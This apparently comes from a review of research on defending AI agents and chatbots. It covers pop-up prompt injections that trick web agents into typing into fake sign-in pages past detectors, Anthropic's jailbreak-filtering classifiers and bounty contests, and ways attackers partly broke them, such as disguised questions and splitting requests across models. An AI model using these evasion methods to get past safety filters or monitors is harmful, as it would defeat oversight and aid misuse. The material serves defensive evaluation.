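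### WARD and the unfamiliar attack

WARD's failure is more surprising because its training included an adaptive attacker. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the detector on about 177,000 examples, then added attacks that a language model had rewritten to get past it. WARD caught every attack in four outside benchmarks, including VPI-Bench, and stayed robust in the paper's own adaptive tests. But on AdaptiveVPI, the default pop-ups compromised agents in 87% to 92% of runs with WARD in place.

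The difference lies in the kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that WARD stops VPI-Bench's openly malicious pop-ups, cutting the compromise rate on the download pages from 82.7% to zero. A notice that a session has expired contains no openly malicious instruction. An adaptive test covers only the attacks that its attacker is allowed to write, and WARD's training may even have steered it away from such notices, since a validator discarded any rewritten attack that it did not classify as a valid malicious injection.

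Zhang and colleagues also retrained the larger WARD model on their own attack pages, which reduced the compromise rate to 0% for both kinds of agent. They then replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the malicious goals. The retrained detector flagged 76.7% of these harmless pages for browser agents and 38.9% for screenshot-only agents, up from 1.1%. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups even when they were harmless. The 0% rate was also measured on fixed pages, without a new adaptive search against the retrained detector.

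A defence that uses only the screenshot cannot avoid some of this trade-off, because a real sign-in notice and a fake one can look identical. None of the tested configurations checks a button's destination against a list of approved sites, though Rahman and Kim found this type of rule effective for an agent's outgoing data.

### False alarms and transfer

To test ordinary use, Zhang and colleagues ran each defence three times on each of ten clean pages and ten pages with a cookie banner. No detector raised an alarm in its 60 runs, but even if the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. The 14% false-alarm rate that Du and colleagues themselves reported for SnapGuard on harmless screenshots is another reason for caution.

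DeAction blocked an action in 5 of 60 harmless runs on screenshot-only agents and in 43 of 60 on browser agents. On browser agents, it resisted adaptation better than any other defence but interrupted most ordinary tasks. It interrupted this many harmless runs yet missed 74% of attacks, probably because an ordinary task can take eight steps, each of which might trigger a block, while an attack needs only two or three.

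Zhang and colleagues then took the adapted pages that had worked on the Qwen agent in at least two of three runs and tried them on two other models with the same defences. The average compromise rate for browser agents was 84.1% with Gemma-4-12B and 94.7% with Muse-Glimmer-30B. For screenshot-only agents it was 92.2% and 83.9%, respectively. Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimised images rarely transfer between models, but a readable request to sign in does not depend on any one model's weights.

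This experiment measures the agents more than the defences. The pages were chosen because they had already got past the defence, and a detector that reads only the screenshot will usually classify a page the same way whichever agent is viewing it. Gemma's compromise rates, for example, were identical with and without SnapGuard. Some failures were also not due to caution. Muse often pressed a key when it should have clicked the button on the browser-extension pop-up, and that pop-up accounted for 69% of the failures on screenshot-only agents across the two models.

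### Mock pages and other limits

The mock pages probably make the agents seem easier to fool than they would be on a working site. Each pop-up has only one button and the website behind it is a static image, so an agent that ignored the pop-up could make little progress on its task. Compromise is also a loose measure of harm, since any text typed into the sign-in page counts, even if it isn't a real password.

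All the agents ran on open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked eight agents on nine simulated websites and got much lower success rates of 15.2% without adaptation and 20.4% with it. It counted an attack as successful only if the website was still in the state the attacker wanted when the run ended.

Adaptation made a far larger difference in other studies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected injections from live websites. According to their abstract, attacks that worked on only a few per cent of tasks when replayed worked on up to 95.41% after a program revised them using the agent's responses. The average across agents was 78.79%. *MUZZLE* (2026) reports 86.7% for its adaptive attacks and 20% for fixed templates, though only on goals for which it already had a working attack. A weak fixed attack leaves more room for improvement, so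 the gain depends on the strength of the fixed attack as well as on the defence.

AdaptiveVPI also leaves out attacks that alter individual pixels, though such attacks exist for web agents. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes a white-box attacker who optimises a picture so that the agent selects and clicks an element the attacker has chosen. A detector that searches for suspicious wording would find none in such a picture.

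## Constitutional Classifiers: a deployed filter tested by outside attackers

Most of the defences described so far are research prototypes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a filter called Constitutional Classifiers in its commercial products and has paid outsiders to attack several versions of it. The filter covers a few dangerous subjects, initially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other harmful requests are handled by the model's own training. The filter has to classify text by its meaning, unlike an exact output check, which searches for a fixed string.

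### From written rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) give examples of permitted content (high-school chemistry) and forbidden content (buying restricted chemicals). A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The developers then translate and paraphrase these, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and use an automated attacker to add more. They train the classifiers on this material and on ordinary harmless requests.

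If a new kind of misuse appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones. The permitted categories help limit over-refusal. A classifier trained only on harmful chemistry examples might learn to block chemistry in general, much as the retrained WARD detector learned to flag harmless pop-ups.

The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore still see the reply word by word. For an answer of $T$ tokens, with $y=1$ if the whole answer is harmful and $y=0$ if not, the main part of the training loss is

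$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big).$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is large when the classifier makes a confident but wrong prediction. Because $y$ describes the whole answer, a harmless first sentence is labelled harmful if the answer later becomes dangerous. This encourages early warnings but may also raise the harm scores of innocent openings.

### Paying people to find a universal jailbreak

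Anthropic paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question on a dangerous subject. A benchmark, by contrast, counts how many prompts from a list get through. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps of a weapons project and could not tell which answers were wrong. The attackers could adapt to the defended system, as in the human contest in the twelve-defence study.

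The first programme ran for two months. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of points that a version of Claude without safeguards typically included. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. Participants received a description of the system's design, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. From usage logs and surveys, Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

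None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as the unprotected model's to count, no report had more than five, and no participant had more than six across all their reports.

No one found a universal jailbreak, but many attacks partly succeeded. By the half-detail standard, four reports contained answers to the hardest question and more than 30 contained answers to the easiest, so attackers who pooled their methods could have got answers to the whole list. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. The most successful participants had mostly made the questions sound harmless, or drawn out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points, so the grader may have been easier to beat than the classifiers.

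One report that at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues do not count it against the classifiers, which is fair, but a real attacker could have used the same error.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for it to be deployed as it was. A revised version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a benchmark of about 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The people in the bounty programme had not attacked this version, so the strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate came from different systems.

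In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by the classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days, but on the last two days four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

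The 3,700-hour figure covers only people who got past at least one question. All 13,960 users together spent more than 10,000 hours, which nearly triples the number of hours per universal jailbreak. Neither figure is the time the winning team needed, since the whole demonstration lasted a week.

### Reading the question and answer together

Further tests revealed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or have the model answer in disguised terms that looked harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replace the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the answer together with its prompt.

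This made the filter use 50% more compute, so they added a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. The first stage passes suspicious exchanges to the second instead of refusing them, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. In this version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the protected model's internal activity. At token $t$, it computes

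$$p_t=\sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\big),$$

where $\psi_t$ is a list of numbers from inside the model, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. The model has already calculated $\psi_t$ in order to write its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

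Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm. They also change the training loss to give little weight to the harmless opening of an answer that later becomes harmful. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two separate classifiers do. This may be partly because the model has to interpret a disguised request to answer it, and the probe reads that model's activity.

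The table compares four versions. A high-risk break is a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal break got answers to all eight. Cost is relative to the first row.

| Version | Attackers' queries | High-risk breaks | Universal breaks | Cost (%) | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
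| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. If the older system added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the newest would add less than 1%.

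Refusals fell by less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. One refusal in 2,000 is still very low, but the refusals mostly affect scientists, since most conversations have nothing to do with the forbidden subjects. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

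There is weaker evidence that the final version is harder to break. It had 0.005 high-risk breaks per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the separate classifiers. But with only 14 breaks in total, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the two systems were equally strong. Anthropic also changed the tests between rounds, replacing half the questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and starting to give participants sample questions with their grading criteria.

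The zero for the two-stage system means only that, according to Cunningham and colleagues, no single jailbreak matched the unprotected model's level of detail on all the questions. That is a stricter standard than matching half the detail. A footnote adds that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Effort as a measure of security

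Attack success rate is the share of goals an attacker reaches within a fixed budget. A bounty programme can instead measure how much work an attacker needs to reach a fixed goal. Operators need to know this about a defence that only slows attackers down.

Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours only sets an upper bound on how often testers would find one, as with the zeros in the BlueSuffix tests. If such jailbreaks occurred at a constant rate, this result would be compatible with one about every 1,600 hours.

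But the rate is not constant, because attackers learn and some are far better than others. In the test of the newest system, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk break, which took its finder 30 hours. The total includes the time of everyone who failed, so the 30 hours is more relevant to the threat from a skilled attacker, although a single case is a poor basis for an average.

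Counting breaks per query has a similar flaw. Beginners who send thousands of attempts that have no chance of working will lower the rate without making the system safer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem slightly by excluding people whose messages rarely triggered a refusal, since they may not have been trying to break the system.

Incentives also affect the result. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day of its public demonstration, and participants first cleared all eight questions on the sixth. The prizes may have attracted better attackers, or the attackers may have needed more time. Participants in the first programme could collect their reward for answers with half the detail of the unprotected model's, so they had little reason to seek more. A person who wants to use a jailbreak, or can sell it for more than the bounty, has no reason to report it.

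The test differed from a real attack in ways that could make the filter look weaker or stronger than it is. Anthropic's graders told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to build a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. But a real attacker can work for longer than a week and choose the questions.

These differences help explain why jailbreaking can look both easy and hard. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of a red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), contrasts social media posts that make models look very easy to break with company papers that make them look difficult to break. A post may show one harmful answer, while Anthropic's main count includes only methods that work on a whole list of questions.

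A narrow jailbreak can still have serious consequences. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic had described the jailbreak that prompted a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The incident therefore did not contradict the company's claim that nobody had found a universal one.

### Automation and the defender's reply

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated black-box attack had succeeded against the deployed classifiers. A record of few breaks by human attackers is therefore a poor guide to the future, since a new tool can suddenly make breaks much easier. The hours people spent in an earlier contest are also little help in estimating the effort needed once a program does the searching.

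Attacks complicated enough to get past a filter can also make the model less capable, as defenders had hoped. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss shrinks as models improve. Across 28 jailbreaks, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on this loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe.

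Anthropic responded to the public break by saying that a demonstration leaves out part of the defence. It had kept the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could study a fixed target. In normal operation, the company can watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, investigate them, and retrain the classifiers when someone finds a weakness. An operator can also close accounts. Participants sent nearly 900 messages each on average, and an ordinary customer who triggered the classifiers that many times would be easy to notice.

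This argument is strong against an attacker who has to experiment on the live service. Anthropic has not released the classifiers, so attackers cannot practise on a private copy as they could with an open model. The argument is weaker against someone who spreads attempts over many accounts or buys a finished method. Repairs also come too late for answers that have already reached a user. The protection that monitoring adds depends on how quickly the operator detects an attack and how much the attacker obtains before then, and the bounty programmes measured neither.

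### Safeguard tests in 2026 system cards

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, dated June, covers a filter of the same design for cyberattacks. Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

A public bounty for these safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work and produced two single-task jailbreaks but no universal one. UK AISI's testers got further in less time, finding a jailbreak for individual questions about hacking within hours. About two days later, they had extended it to some multi-step tasks, though they could not reliably complete long ones. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

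The bounty's conditions explain part of this difference. Participants could not automate attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. In the public part, they attacked a different model with similar but not identical safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges these limits, and UK AISI warns against using its times to compare models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 goes beyond the division into universal and narrow jailbreaks by rating severity according to how much capability the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic had not found a jailbreak it rated critical on this scale. Its tests include an automated attacker that can send 400 messages and backtrack after a block. A program checks whether the attack achieved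 its goal, which is more reliable than a judge's opinion of the text.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. It never got a complete working attack from that model alone, but in four sessions it produced one by combining individually permitted help from Fable 5.1 with work from a weaker model. Glukhov and colleagues had warned in 2023 that filters would struggle to catch harmful requests split into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic responded that weaker models could probably have produced comparable results on their own.

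Other developers' published figures look more like benchmark scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure measures the model's own refusals, but OpenAI also uses classifiers and later reviews suspicious activity. In the model's system card, OpenAI also describes outside testing, new automated attacks and reruns of jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The reruns can confirm that a repair still works, but because they use a fixed set of attacks, they do not show how long it would take to find a new jailbreak.

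xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 0.00 on plain harmful requests and 0.01 or 0.02 when a user adds a jailbreak. The same table lists 0.30 on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, so the near-zero figures apply only to chat. Google (2026) describes its approach more generally, as a combination of large-scale evaluations, red teaming and filters outside the model. Google DeepMind publishes the results for individual models in separate safety reports.

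Much less of this evidence concerns image jailbreaks. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty programme put text in pictures, but Sharma and colleagues give no separate success rate for those attempts. The cyber safeguards sections of the two Anthropic cards mention no image attacks. OpenAI describes a monitor that checks text and pictures, but it protects the image-generation tool, so it does not show whether a picture can make a chatbot give forbidden instructions. Classifiers that read the answer may well catch many image jailbreaks, because the harmful output is still text. A bounty for universal jailbreaks that work through images would test this directly.
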